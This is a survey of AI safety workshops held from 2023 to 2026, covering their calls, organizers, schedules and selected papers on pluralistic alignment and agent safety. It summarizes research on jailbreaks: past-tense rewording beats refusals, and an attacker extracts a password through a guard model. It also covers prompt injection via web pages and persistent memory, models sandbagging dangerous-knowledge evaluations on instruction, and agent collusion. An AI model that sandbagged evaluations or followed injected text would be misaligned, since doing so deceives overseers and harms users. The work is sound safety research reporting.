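The table compares the two workshops on the ten topics in the Safe Generative AI call and three more that Red Teaming GenAI's organizers raised. For topics those organizers did not name, Red Teaming GenAI's entry is inferred from their aims and the papers they accepted.

| Topic | Red Teaming GenAI | Safe Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or biased content | Yes | Yes |
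| Adversarial attacks | Yes, the main subject | Yes |
| Privacy and security | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and fairness | Yes, as discriminatory output | Yes |
| Ethics of deployment | Unlikely without a test of a model | Yes |
| Situations unlike the training data | If the paper tests for failures | Yes |
| Overconfidence in generated content | If the paper tests for failures | Yes |
| Robustness and reliability | Yes | Yes |
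| Safe exploration | Unlikely | Yes |
| Evaluation | Yes, with an emphasis on numbers | Yes |
| Copyright violations | Yes | Not listed, but accepted |
| Erasing unwanted knowledge | Yes | Not listed, but accepted |
| Benchmarks that go out of date | Yes | Yes, as evaluation |

Six of the ten topics clearly fit both calls, and two more would fit Red Teaming GenAI if the paper included the right kind of test. Only the ethics of deployment and safe exploration clearly belonged to Safe Generative AI alone. Any paper that Red Teaming GenAI accepted would probably also have been on topic for Safe Generative AI. Liu's (2024) mailing-list announcement, *Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, described that workshop's scope even more loosely, as AI safety related to language models, multimodal models, reinforcement learning or generative models.

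*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* was a poster at Red Teaming GenAI and both a poster and a talk at Safe Generative AI. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that models that refuse a harmful request often comply when it is reworded in the past tense. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, complied with 1 per cent of direct requests and with 88 per cent when the researchers had 20 attempts to reword each one in the past tense. They also found that developers could remove this weakness by including examples of it in training.

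The difference in emphasis is clearer in the accepted papers than in the calls for papers. Eleven of Red Teaming GenAI's 38 titles contain the phrase "red teaming", compared with three of about 170 at Safe Generative AI. Three Red Teaming GenAI organizers, Cherepanova, Zou and Nil-Jana Akpinar, had a paper at Safe Generative AI on making language models fairer on tabular data. The paper involves no attacker, so it fit Safe Generative AI better.

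The breadth and timing of the Safe Generative AI call probably help to explain the workshop's size. The organizers set a deadline of 2 October, the day after submissions closed for ICLR 2025, and welcomed papers under review there. They accepted papers in NeurIPS or ICLR format, so an author who had just finished an ICLR submission could send it to the workshop the next day with little extra work if it fitted in eight pages. The organizers planned to announce decisions on 9 October, which gave reviewers a week. The published NeurIPS timetable required workshops to decide by 30 September, so either the conference relaxed that date or the organizers missed it.

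Attendees could have gone to parts of both workshops. The invited talks overlapped all morning, but Red Teaming GenAI's poster session began at noon, during Safe Generative AI's lunch break, and Safe Generative AI's poster session began at 3 p.m.

### "No workshop focusing on this topic"

In NeurIPS's abstract for the *Safe Generative AI* workshop, the organizers noted that generative AI had raised safety concerns and wrote that "there has been no workshop focusing on this topic in the past two years". That sentence is missing from the introduction on the workshop's own website. They added that their workshop was "very needed for the community". The wording suggests that they carried the passage over from their proposal, where they had to persuade reviewers to accept the workshop.

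NeurIPS took proposals for its 2024 workshops until 7 June 2024, so the two years in question run from about June 2022. SoLaR's first edition took place within that period, at NeurIPS in December 2023, six months before the proposal was due. It dealt with language models, which the organizers of Safe Generative AI named first among generative models, and its call also covered safety. On an ordinary reading, SoLaR alone makes the sentence false.

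Next Generation of AI Safety is a less straightforward counterexample. It took place at ICML on 26 July 2024, seven weeks after the NeurIPS deadline for workshop applications and two weeks after NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions. When the organizers of Safe Generative AI applied, the ICML workshop had not yet happened, but they could have known it was coming because its paper submissions had closed on 30 May.

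Other workshops also cast doubt on the claim. ICLR held workshops on secure and trustworthy language models and on reliable and responsible foundation models on 11 May 2024. In June, a computer-vision conference hosted a workshop that its organizers also seem to have considered the first of its kind, since CVF's *ReGenAI* (2024) gives its full title as "First Workshop on Responsible Generative AI". Another workshop, *The Dark Side of Generative AIs and Beyond*, took place in Milan in September. Yamada (2024) announced it in July, with misinformation, legal questions and ethics among its subjects.

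The sentence is true if it carries three limits that the organizers did not state. "This topic" has to mean the safety of generative models of every kind, including those that produce images or scientific designs, which excludes SoLaR because it covered only language. "Workshop" has to mean a workshop at NeurIPS, which excludes the two at ICLR. The sentence also has to be read as of the date of the proposal. Without the second limit, the ICLR workshop on foundation models is a serious counterexample, since that term covers image generators as well as chatbots. The only available objection is that some foundation models don't generate anything, which is weak support for a claim that a subject has been neglected.

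With all three limits, the claim does much less to justify a new workshop. It shows that nobody had run an event of exactly this scope at this conference, which is true of most proposals. The organizers may not have known about the earlier workshops, which were scattered across conferences under different names, and nobody kept a common list. They also had a reason to stress novelty, since many proposals competed for each place. The organizers of the 2022 workshop on trustworthy machine learning had made a similarly doubtful claim to be first.

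Reviewers had a chance to question the sentence. Salim and colleagues report that almost every proposal had at least two reviews and that the chairs released the comments to the applicants. Those comments are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone objected. The sentence was still in the NeurIPS programme in December, after the workshops in Vienna and Milan, and with Red Teaming GenAI due to start at the same hour.

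## The Pluralistic Alignment workshops of 2024 and 2026

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop met at NeurIPS on 14 December 2024, a day before Safe Generative AI. It focused on the single question of how an AI system should behave when the people it serves disagree, whereas Safe Generative AI covered almost any safety concern.

### What an average hides

Training on human feedback usually gives each possible answer a single score that is meant to hold for everyone. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 70 pick the short one. Under the usual statistical model, which statisticians call Bradley-Terry-Luce, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

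P(short beats long) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − l))

where s is the score of the short answer and l the score of the long one. A result of 70 per cent gives a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Two different groups of people would produce the same gap. In the first, all 100 are close to indifferent, and each would pick the short answer seven times in ten. In the second, 70 people always want the short answer and 30 always want the long one. A chatbot trained to maximize the score will give everybody short answers. This matters little in the first group, but in the second, 30 people get the answer they like less every time, and the scores don't show that they exist. Such training loses information about who the raters are and, as one of the 2023 SoLaR papers had shown, about how strongly they feel.

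Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this method treats variation between people as noise when it is information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds a commercial reason for treating it that way. Companies want a product that behaves consistently and works at scale, which favors a single coherent style of answer, so better statistics alone may not change much.

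### Three forms of pluralism

The *Roadmap* gives three definitions of a pluralistic model. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a country should drastically reduce immigration.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once, in this case the main positions for and against. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. This form suits advice, but it is hard to decide how wide the window should be. If it is too wide, the model will present a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one.

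A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a far-left or far-right view of immigration. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow. A perspective defined too broadly, such as that of a whole nationality, can also become a stereotype.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 80 per cent of that population opposes the cut, the model answers "no" 80 per cent of the time. This is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a population, but a person seeking advice would get an answer that depended on chance. The model would also express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions.

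They also tested whether alignment training makes models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. Before and after the training, they compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on opinion and personality with people's answers. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the proportions of answers are identical and rises as they diverge. On the opinion questions, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma model and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also rose in almost every other comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the researchers were unsure whether they had the right pre-alignment version.

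The distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26, so even before alignment training, every model was further from each country than the two countries were from each other. The tests were small and the models are now old, and Sorensen and colleagues called for larger experiments.

### The first edition

The 2024 workshop had nine organizers, including Mitchell Gordon, who had co-written the *Roadmap*. NeurIPS lists more than 40 papers for the workshop. Most of the contributors were computer scientists, but the economist Glen Weyl co-wrote one paper and Ariel Procaccia, who studies voting and fair division, co-wrote another.

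Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, gave a keynote on "Philosophical Foundations for Pluralistic Alignment" (Stone, *NeurIPS Keynote*, 2025). NeurIPS also lists a 45-minute *Keynote Talk* by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how machines handle concepts, but the programme has no abstract for it. (Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher, was on SoLaR's panel the same day.) Michael Bernstein (2024), who works on human-computer interaction, gave another keynote.

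Some contributors questioned whether pluralism belongs inside a single model. In *Model Plurality*, Lu and Van Kleek (2024) examined each stage of producing models, from data and architecture to fine-tuning and the wider market, and asked which incentives keep models alike and what would make them more varied.

### PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single score with a map on which each answer and each user has a position. In this model, a user prefers whichever answer is closer to their own position. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed this "ideal point" model, which political scientists have long used (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026).

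Learning a separate position for every user would take a lot of data. Chen and colleagues instead assume a small number of typical positions, or prototypes, and treat each user as a weighted mixture of them. In a simplified one-dimensional version, a prototype for brief answers might sit at 0 and one for detailed answers at 10. A user with a weight of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second sits at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. This user prefers an answer at 2, which is one step away, to an answer at 8, which is five steps away.

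PAL learns the map and the prototypes from all users' comparisons together. For a new user it learns only the weights, which takes a limited number of comparisons. PAL also finds the dimensions on which people differ in the data. Chen and colleagues argued that earlier proposals, including the *Roadmap*'s, left the designer to choose those dimensions in advance.

Researchers tested PAL on human choices between AI-generated images, adding colour filters to create two groups of users with opposite tastes. In one version, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for a model that assumed a single set of preferences.

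The advantage nearly vanished on real choices. On a set of comparisons between text summaries, one prototype gave 59.3 per cent accuracy and five gave 59.7. Chen and colleagues blamed the way researchers collect such data. The people who built the summary dataset had kept only labellers who agreed with them often enough. Labellers of the image dataset had followed a common rubric, and they disagreed on only 701 (about 6 per cent) of the 12,487 image pairs that different users had judged. The test portion contained no disagreement. Researchers cannot properly test a method for modelling disagreement on data from which they have already removed it, so the best evidence for PAL comes from disagreement that Chen and colleagues introduced themselves. They also presented the paper at a second NeurIPS workshop that year.

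### Taking turns

PAL predicts what each person wants, but it doesn't settle what to do when a single decision affects people who want different things. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) proposed satisfying them at different times. It called this "temporal pluralism" and presented it as a new form of pluralism alongside the *Roadmap*'s three.

Klassen and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. Scoring the assistant requires choosing how to measure each friend's satisfaction, when to check it, and how to combine the results. They count how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant, check after every ten dinners, and multiply all the counts together.

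Suppose the five friends each have a different favourite and dine together 20 times. If the assistant rotates evenly, each friend has had their favourite twice after ten dinners and four times after 20, for a score of 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. Another assistant might favour two friends at first, giving counts of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 after ten dinners, and then even them out so that everyone ends with four. Its score is 12 × 1,024 = 12,288. If the counts were checked only at the end, the two assistants would score the same. If they were checked after every dinner, both would score zero, because four friends would not have had their favourite after the first.

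Distributional pluralism comes close to this, since an assistant that picks a friend at random each night will satisfy everyone equally often in the long run. But a given friend would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of never getting their favourite in the first ten dinners. Taking turns avoids that, but requires the assistant to remember past decisions.

The proposal is not backed by experiments and works best for a fixed group that makes repeated decisions. A chatbot's users are mostly strangers, and a good answer to one user doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Klassen and colleagues also noted that people with similar preferences are easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to make its users more alike. Carroll and colleagues raised the same concern in their work on influenceable preferences.

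### Kasirzadeh on value-washing

All these proposals involve choices that engineers might mistake for technical details, such as how to combine people's ratings. Suppose ten people score two answers, A and B, out of ten. Seven give A a 9 and three give it a 1, while all ten give B a 6. On a simple average, A wins by 6.6 to 6. If the worst-off person's rating decides, B wins by 6 to 1. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula with a single adjustable number, α, that moves between these two rules. At α = 0 the formula gives the simple average, and higher values favour the worst-off more. B is already ahead at α = 1, by 6 to about 4.7, but the ratings don't determine which α is right.

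Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher now at Carnegie Mellon University, examined such choices in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), which separates them into two levels. First-order choices settle what counts as a value and how to measure and implement it. Second-order choices settle who has the legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and by what process. In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a short talk that the research organization FAR.AI dates to October 2024, she said that many projects made first-order choices almost at random, with little justification and no grounding in existing theories of pluralism.

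She warned that this could lead to "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to diversity hides an approach that is fundamentally monistic.

 

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines value monism as the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else and allows all things to be ranked on one scale. Pluralists hold that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. A company could ask thousands of people in fifty countries which of two answers is more helpful, then average their votes. The raters would be diverse, but the company would have chosen helpfulness as the only value that counted and averaging as the way to combine opinions.

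The *Roadmap* is vulnerable to part of this criticism, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their proposed benchmarks trade one value off against another, and they concede that these benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with many philosophers' view that such trade-offs are impossible. They also deliberately left open whose values a system should follow, which Kasirzadeh counts among the first-order choices.

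Kasirzadeh changed her remedy as the paper developed. In the abstract in the workshop's programme, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, she promises metrics for how deep and broad a system's pluralism is. In the final abstract, she instead proposes "value cards" to track the choices behind a system, and argues that no single implementation of pluralism is correct. The later proposal fits her argument better, since any one scale of pluralism would itself depend on a contestable choice. It also makes value-washing harder to prove, because a card can expose an arbitrary choice, but readers still have to judge whether the people who made that choice had the authority to do so.

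### The second edition

The workshop returned on 11 July 2026 at ICML in Seoul. According to ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, the organizers wanted to combine technical work on collecting preferences and balancing objectives with lessons from established methods of governance and consensus-building. They invited people from AI safety, political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction.

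Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) lists 14 suggested topics, only three of them under machine learning. One of the others is how to deal with AI that represents values some cultural groups find offensive. The *Roadmap* had relied on limits on what counts as reasonable to handle that problem, but did not specify them.

Four of the nine organizers had also run the first edition: Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and Amy Zhang. The five new organizers included Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, both co-authors of the *Roadmap*, and two researchers from Korean universities. The four invited speakers included Gordon, who had helped organize the first edition, and Kasirzadeh, a critic of work in the organizers' own field. Two of the three panelists listed on the workshop's site came from Google or Google DeepMind.

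The organizers promised at least three reviewers for each paper and allowed two weeks between the submission deadline and their decisions. Citing the "high volume of submissions", they then adopted an ICML policy requiring every submission to include an author willing to review. Since each paper needs three reviews and supplies at least one reviewer, reviewers handle about three papers each, however many are submitted. The policy also matches McAllister and Gal's advice to recruit about as many reviewers as submissions.

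The rule has drawbacks. Authors who have never reviewed will judge other people's work, and an expert on voting law may receive a paper on training methods. A philosopher with no interest in reviewing machine-learning papers might decide not to submit, which would hurt a workshop that wants people from outside the field. The organizers did not say how many papers they received.

### A subfield under one name

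Pluralistic Alignment is the only one of the six NeurIPS 2024 workshops in the narrow count that appears under the same title on a 2026 list from any of the three conferences. The *Roadmap* had appeared as a preprint ten months before the first edition, so the workshop didn't create its subject, but it gave people who had taken up the idea a regular place to meet. Only four of the papers on NeurIPS's 2024 list share an author with the *Roadmap*, which suggests that the idea had already spread well beyond the group that defined it.

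Between the two workshops, Gordon covered pluralistic alignment as part of a NeurIPS tutorial, *Pluralistic and Collective Alignment* (2025), and Sorensen wrote a doctoral dissertation on it. Other researchers built directly on the 2024 papers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give the full range of reasonable answers, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) extends Klassen and colleagues' question about changing values to the people who evaluate models.

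Workshops with similar names followed at conferences on language and vision. PlurVA-LLM (2026) announced the "First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs" at AACL, a computational linguistics conference. It offers an archival track, which the ICML workshop does not. PANDORA's *About the Workshop*, like the *Roadmap*, describes human disagreement as a reflection of pluralism and not noise to remove. The MAPS workshop's *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society* brings the theme to computer vision. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, cites papers from both the ICML workshop and PANDORA, so at least some researchers follow more than one of these venues.

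Researchers have already begun to use the shared vocabulary differently. Shetty and colleagues organize their survey around the *Roadmap*'s three forms, but they define a reasonable answer as one that the majority would agree on, while Sorensen and colleagues required agreement only from significant swaths of the population. On the immigration question, with its 80 to 20 split, the survey's definition taken literally would exclude the minority's answer, which Overton pluralism is supposed to protect.

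The term "distributional" has a similar problem. Shetty and colleagues list 18 distributional methods, including PAL, which predicts the preferences of different users. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), written seven months later, finds that few papers try to make a model's answers match the spread of values in a population, which is how the *Roadmap* originally defined distributional alignment. PAL would need a further step, turning its predictions into answers, to meet that definition.

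## Workshops on safe and trustworthy agents

Language-model agents can book a trip, edit files or send email for their users, often over dozens of steps that nobody watches. Workshops on the safety of such agents ran at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024 and at ICLR and ICML in 2026, and another is due at NeurIPS in December 2026.

### What changes when a model can act

According to ICLR's 2026 workshop *Agents in the Wild*, agent safety differs from ordinary safety problems mainly because agents act on their own and make decisions that people cannot undo. For example, a user can check a chatbot's hotel advice before paying, but an agent that holds the user's card may pay first.

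Tools also expose agents to attack. To book a room, an agent has to read web pages written by strangers, whereas a chatbot without tools or access to outside documents sees only what its developer and user give it. Because a language model receives both its instructions and the pages it reads as text, it can mistake a sentence hidden in a web page for an instruction from the user. Researchers call this prompt injection.

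Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake, if errors are independent. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, so they may complete the task more often than this. A long task can also go wrong without any faulty step. For example, a company may permit an agent to look up a customer's record, summarize it, and email a supplier, but the agent leaks private data if it emails that summary to the supplier.

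Agents are harder to test than chatbots. A tester can judge a chatbot by reading its reply, but an agent may report that it cancelled the right order when it cancelled the wrong one. The tester therefore has to build a working copy of the shop's ordering system, run the agent in it, and check the orders afterwards.

Agents may also interact with other agents. Ten agents that can all contact one another form 45 pairs, and testing each agent alone does not test how any pair interacts.

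### Multi-Agent Security

A workshop on groups of agents took place on 16 December 2023, the same day as SoLaR's first edition. NeurIPS had accepted it as "Multi-Agent Security: Risks and Opportunities", and its subtitle later became "Security as Key to AI Safety". Mehta (2023), one of the six organizers, wrote in the August announcement, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop*, that people in cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share what they knew. The organizers wanted them to draw up a joint blueprint of the security problems that many interacting AI systems would create.

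They defined security very broadly. In the call for papers, MASEC (2023), it covered a person's freedom from threats and coercion as well as data privacy, and extended to companies and nations. The suggested topics included:

- attacks on AI systems, and AI systems that deceive people;
- collusion in marketplaces;
- "zero-trust" designs, in which no participant counts as safe by default;
- failures without an attacker, such as network congestion and deadlock;
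- whether purely defensive technology is possible, since one party's defences can look like a threat to another.

In his keynote abstract, Lewis Hammond, research director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued that advanced multi-agent systems would soon be in use, including where the stakes are high. He added that their risks differ in kind from those of a single agent and that too few people were working on them (Hammond, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2023). A four-member panel, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Stephen McAleer of Carnegie Mellon University, debated how to make AI more secure (NeurIPS, *Panel Debate*, 2023).

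NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security* lists 16 contributed papers, each with a scheduled talk. In one, Mikhail Terekhov and four colleagues had one language model guard a password while another tried to get it. In some trials, a third model stood between the two, instructed to keep the password from leaking. The attacker could still extract it through the intermediary. Guarding a password is much simpler than what most agents do, and the models are now old. But testing any one model alone would have missed this weakness, because the attacker never communicated directly with the model it was manipulating.

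Gabriel Mukobi and three colleagues tested the reliability of language models in a simulation where the models made military and diplomatic decisions for rival countries. Even in neutral scenarios, the models occasionally chose aggressive actions, and the researchers could not find a pattern that predicted when. Models also differed widely in how readily they escalated. A simulation can't show how the models would behave inside a real government, where officials would review their advice.

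Other papers did not involve language models. Keegan Harris, Steven Wu and Maria-Florina Balcan studied Stackelberg games, a standard model in security research in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker responds. In their paper, the defender could be an airport deciding where to send patrols.

### Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents

In July 2024, ICML's TiFA workshop had a track on agents. The track's organizers argued in *Future Frontiers in Trustworthy Foundation Model Agents* (2024) that a trustworthy evaluation of an agent must cover more than the safety, factuality and robustness of its underlying model.

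NeurIPS held a full-day workshop, Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, on 15 December 2024. Its six organizers included Dawn Song, Bo Li and Karthik Narasimhan, who had co-written a paper at Multi-Agent Security. In their abstract, the organizers noted that developers had begun to equip language models and other foundation models with tools, planning and basic memory. They expected more autonomy to make these systems more useful but harder to trust, and wanted researchers to identify and manage the risks in advance. They added that interactions between agents create further problems.

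The invited speakers included David Bau, a panelist at SoLaR's first edition, and David Krueger, one of its organizers. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois and Yu Su of Ohio State University also spoke. The day ended with a panel of almost an hour.

The Open-World Agents workshop ran at the same time. Its organizers wanted agents that could reason and make decisions in varied, changing environments, and they listed "emerging ethical considerations" last among many related fields. A researcher whose agent performed well but sometimes did damage could have gone to either workshop, and would probably have been asked different questions at each.

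The NeurIPS workshop *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* lists 27 papers. In one of them, Giorgio Piatti and five colleagues tested whether language-model agents could share a resource without using it up. In one scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second. That is less than the 60 tons the agents try to catch, so they empty the lake in the third month.

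All but the most capable models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups that could discuss their catch did better. Most of the models could not work out how their own catch would affect the group later. Prompting each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did improved the results. No agent was malicious or broke a rule, so a test for harmful answers would not have detected the problem.

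Agents need evaluations like the one Rogerio Bonatti and colleagues built. They gave agents more than 150 tasks on a real Windows computer, such as changing settings or editing documents, and used programs to check the state of the machine afterwards. Their own agent completed 19.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 74.5 per cent for people working without help. Agents have improved greatly since 2024, so the gap is out of date, but the method can still be used with newer models. Someone must write a correct check for every task, and a check can miss damage elsewhere on the machine because it tests only for the result the task required.

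Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter, who study whether tests reveal everything a model can do, co-wrote three of the 27 papers. In one, their team told leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on general questions. The study used multiple-choice questions rather than agent tasks, but its result matters for deciding whether an agent is safe to release, because that decision usually depends on such tests.

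### A gap in 2025

NeurIPS held no direct successor in 2025, when no workshop title in Mexico City or San Diego combined language-model agents with safety, trust or security. The closest in Mexico City was the Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems, which the narrow count excludes because it covers only robotics. According to NeurIPS, its organizers were concerned that robots and self-driving vehicles often work as "black boxes" and behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Like software agents, these machines act in the world and can do irreversible harm, but they don't read web pages written by strangers.

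NORA, another workshop in Mexico City, was about agents but not about safety. Its organizers wanted to use knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, to help agents that forget what they have learned or run out of room for context. A year later, safety researchers were worrying about agents that retain too much information.

### Agents in the Wild

On 1 December 2025, ICLR accepted Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond. Song and seven others, all from the University of California or Virginia Tech, ran it in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. They called it "the first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. Song had helped organize Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents 16 months earlier, so the claim to be first depends on the phrase "in the wild". The agents discussed at the 2024 workshop already used tools and software, so the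 distinction is thin.

The call for papers, on the workshop's site Agents in the Wild (2026), lists 12 topics. Several are familiar concerns about language models applied to agents, such as "agentic hallucination and factuality" and "agentic fairness and bias". Others apply mainly to agents, including computer use, benchmarks for agents, and safety over long tasks. Submissions could be ten pages or four. The organizers allowed authors to use AI for help with writing but refused AI-generated papers.

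The workshop received 235 submissions, about two and a half times the average that ICLR organizers had expected a year earlier. Its eight invited speakers came from universities, companies such as Scale AI and Amazon, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, one of the speakers, Devina Jain, criticized the usual practice of testing agents' security with attacks that researchers write by hand. Writing them takes a lot of work, and an attack that succeeds on one model often fails on another. Jain proposed competitions between attacking and defending teams instead, drawing on a large one that covered prompt injection, data theft and policy breaches.

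Competitions are useful because attackers adapt to each new defence, as they would outside a laboratory. But scores from two competitions are hard to compare, because a lower attack success rate in the later one could mean better defences or weaker attackers.

ICML accepted the second edition of Agents in the Wild on 1 April 2026, 25 days before the first took place. The organizers wrote in ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* that they were building on the first workshop's success, citing the submissions it had received and the 800 attendees they expected. Reviewers could not have judged the quality of the talks or the usefulness of the panel, because neither had happened yet.

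| Step | ICLR, Rio de Janeiro | ICML, Seoul | NeurIPS, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference accepts the workshop | 1 December 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 2026 |
| Submissions open | 5 January | 10 April | |
| Submissions close | 5 February | 1 May | 29 August (NeurIPS's suggested date) |
| Decisions on papers | 1 March | 15 May | |
| Workshop | 26 April | 10 or 11 July | 11 or 12 December |

The organizers opened submissions for the Seoul workshop 16 days before the Rio workshop, which was on a Sunday, and closed them the following Friday. Presenters in Rio had five days to act on criticism of their posters before submitting to Seoul. The reviewing period was 14 days for Seoul, down from 24 for Rio. The published rules did not stop authors from submitting the same paper to both workshops, since the organizers welcomed work recently accepted elsewhere.

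Three of the eight organizers stayed on for Seoul, among them Chenguang Wang of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Song moved from organizer to invited speaker. The draft programme on the Seoul site, Agents in the Wild (2026), had eight half-hour invited talks and only three contributed talks of five minutes each, so most authors could present their work only at the two 50-minute poster sessions. The panel was scheduled for 1 p.m., as in ICLR's *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026), and the second invited talk had the same slot as in Rio. The organizers probably used one plan for both workshops.

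If the third edition goes ahead in Sydney, the series will have run three times in under eight months. SoLaR took almost two years to reach its third edition, and Pluralistic Alignment held its second 19 months after its first. Research on agents changes fast enough that papers from April may need updating by December, but such short gaps leave little time to assess what the previous workshop achieved.

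Reliability and evaluation are among the 12 topics of Agents in the Wild, and they were also getting their own workshops. ICLR's similarly named *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025) took place in Rio on the same day and dealt with uncertainty and hallucination in agents. ICML accepted Failure Modes in Agentic AI, whose subtitle includes "reproducible triggers" and "verified fixes", from its many proposals on agentic AI. The NeurIPS 2026 list includes Who Verifies the Agents? and a workshop on managing agents that manage other agents.

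### From many parties to one product

The organizers of 2023 and 2026 used the word "agent" for rather different things.

| | Multi-Agent Security, 2023 | Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, 2024 | Agents in the Wild, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Driverless cars, digital assistants, and the people and institutions around them | A foundation model with tools, planning and basic memory | A product that works on the open web, with tools and lasting memory |
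| Stage of use | Partly in the future | Early, with wider uses to come | Already in use at scale |
| Other agents | The whole subject | A further set of problems | One of 12 topics |

In 2023 the organizers counted people, institutions and the rules of a platform as parts of a multi-agent system, and did not focus on a particular product. "Challenges with Large Language Models" was one of more than 30 listed topics. Many of the others came from economics and game theory, such as the design of markets that are hard to cheat. The organizers were concerned with how parties with different interests could cooperate without coercion.

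By 2026 the organizers mentioned specific systems, such as Operator, OpenAI's agent that uses a web browser for tasks like booking trips, and the open-source agent OpenClaw. They had dropped market design and coercion from the list of topics and added hallucination, benchmarks and further training of the model. The typical question was now what one deployed agent might do with its access. NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* added persistent memory to the dangers and described the risks as "no longer hypothetical". Persistent memory makes prompt injection worse because an agent that stores a planted instruction may follow it weeks later, in a task unrelated to the page it came from.

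Groups of agents have since returned as a concern. The organizers of the Seoul workshop noted that OpenClaw had enabled communities of agents with hardly any human oversight, and listed multi-agent coordination among the resulting "novel challenges". The 2023 workshop had focused almost entirely on groups of agents. A year before Seoul, its first-listed organizer, Schroeder de Witt (2025), argued in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents need to communicate freely to handle unfamiliar tasks, but that the same freedom lets them collude in secret, attack in coordinated swarms and pass a jailbreak from one to the next.

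## Overlap in topics, organizers, papers and dates

The six NeurIPS 2024 workshops in the narrow count overlapped in topics, organizers and speakers, accepted papers, and meeting hours, but two workshops that overlapped a lot in one of these often overlapped little in another. Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents ("Agents" below) listed almost no topics in common with SoLaR, yet at least a quarter of its papers were also at SoLaR.

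The sixth workshop was the Workshop on Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models ("Multimodal" below). Its organizers worried about models that invent facts or produce harmful images. According to the 14 December programme (NeurIPS, 2024), they wanted developers to prevent these faults during data selection and training, because repairing a finished model takes more resources.

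### A grid of ten topics

In the grid below, "Yes" means that the organizers named the topic in a call for papers, abstract or statement of aims. The grid also includes Evaluating Evaluations, a workshop from the wide count, for comparison.

| Topic | SoLaR | Agents | Red Teaming GenAI | Safe Generative AI | Multimodal | Pluralistic Alignment | Evaluating Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
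| Bias and fairness | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| Security and jailbreaks | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Evaluation | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness or truthfulness | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Images, audio or video | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Copyright or memorization | | | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Conflicting values | | | | | | Yes | |
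| Law and policy | Yes | | | | | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents | Yes | Yes | | | | | |

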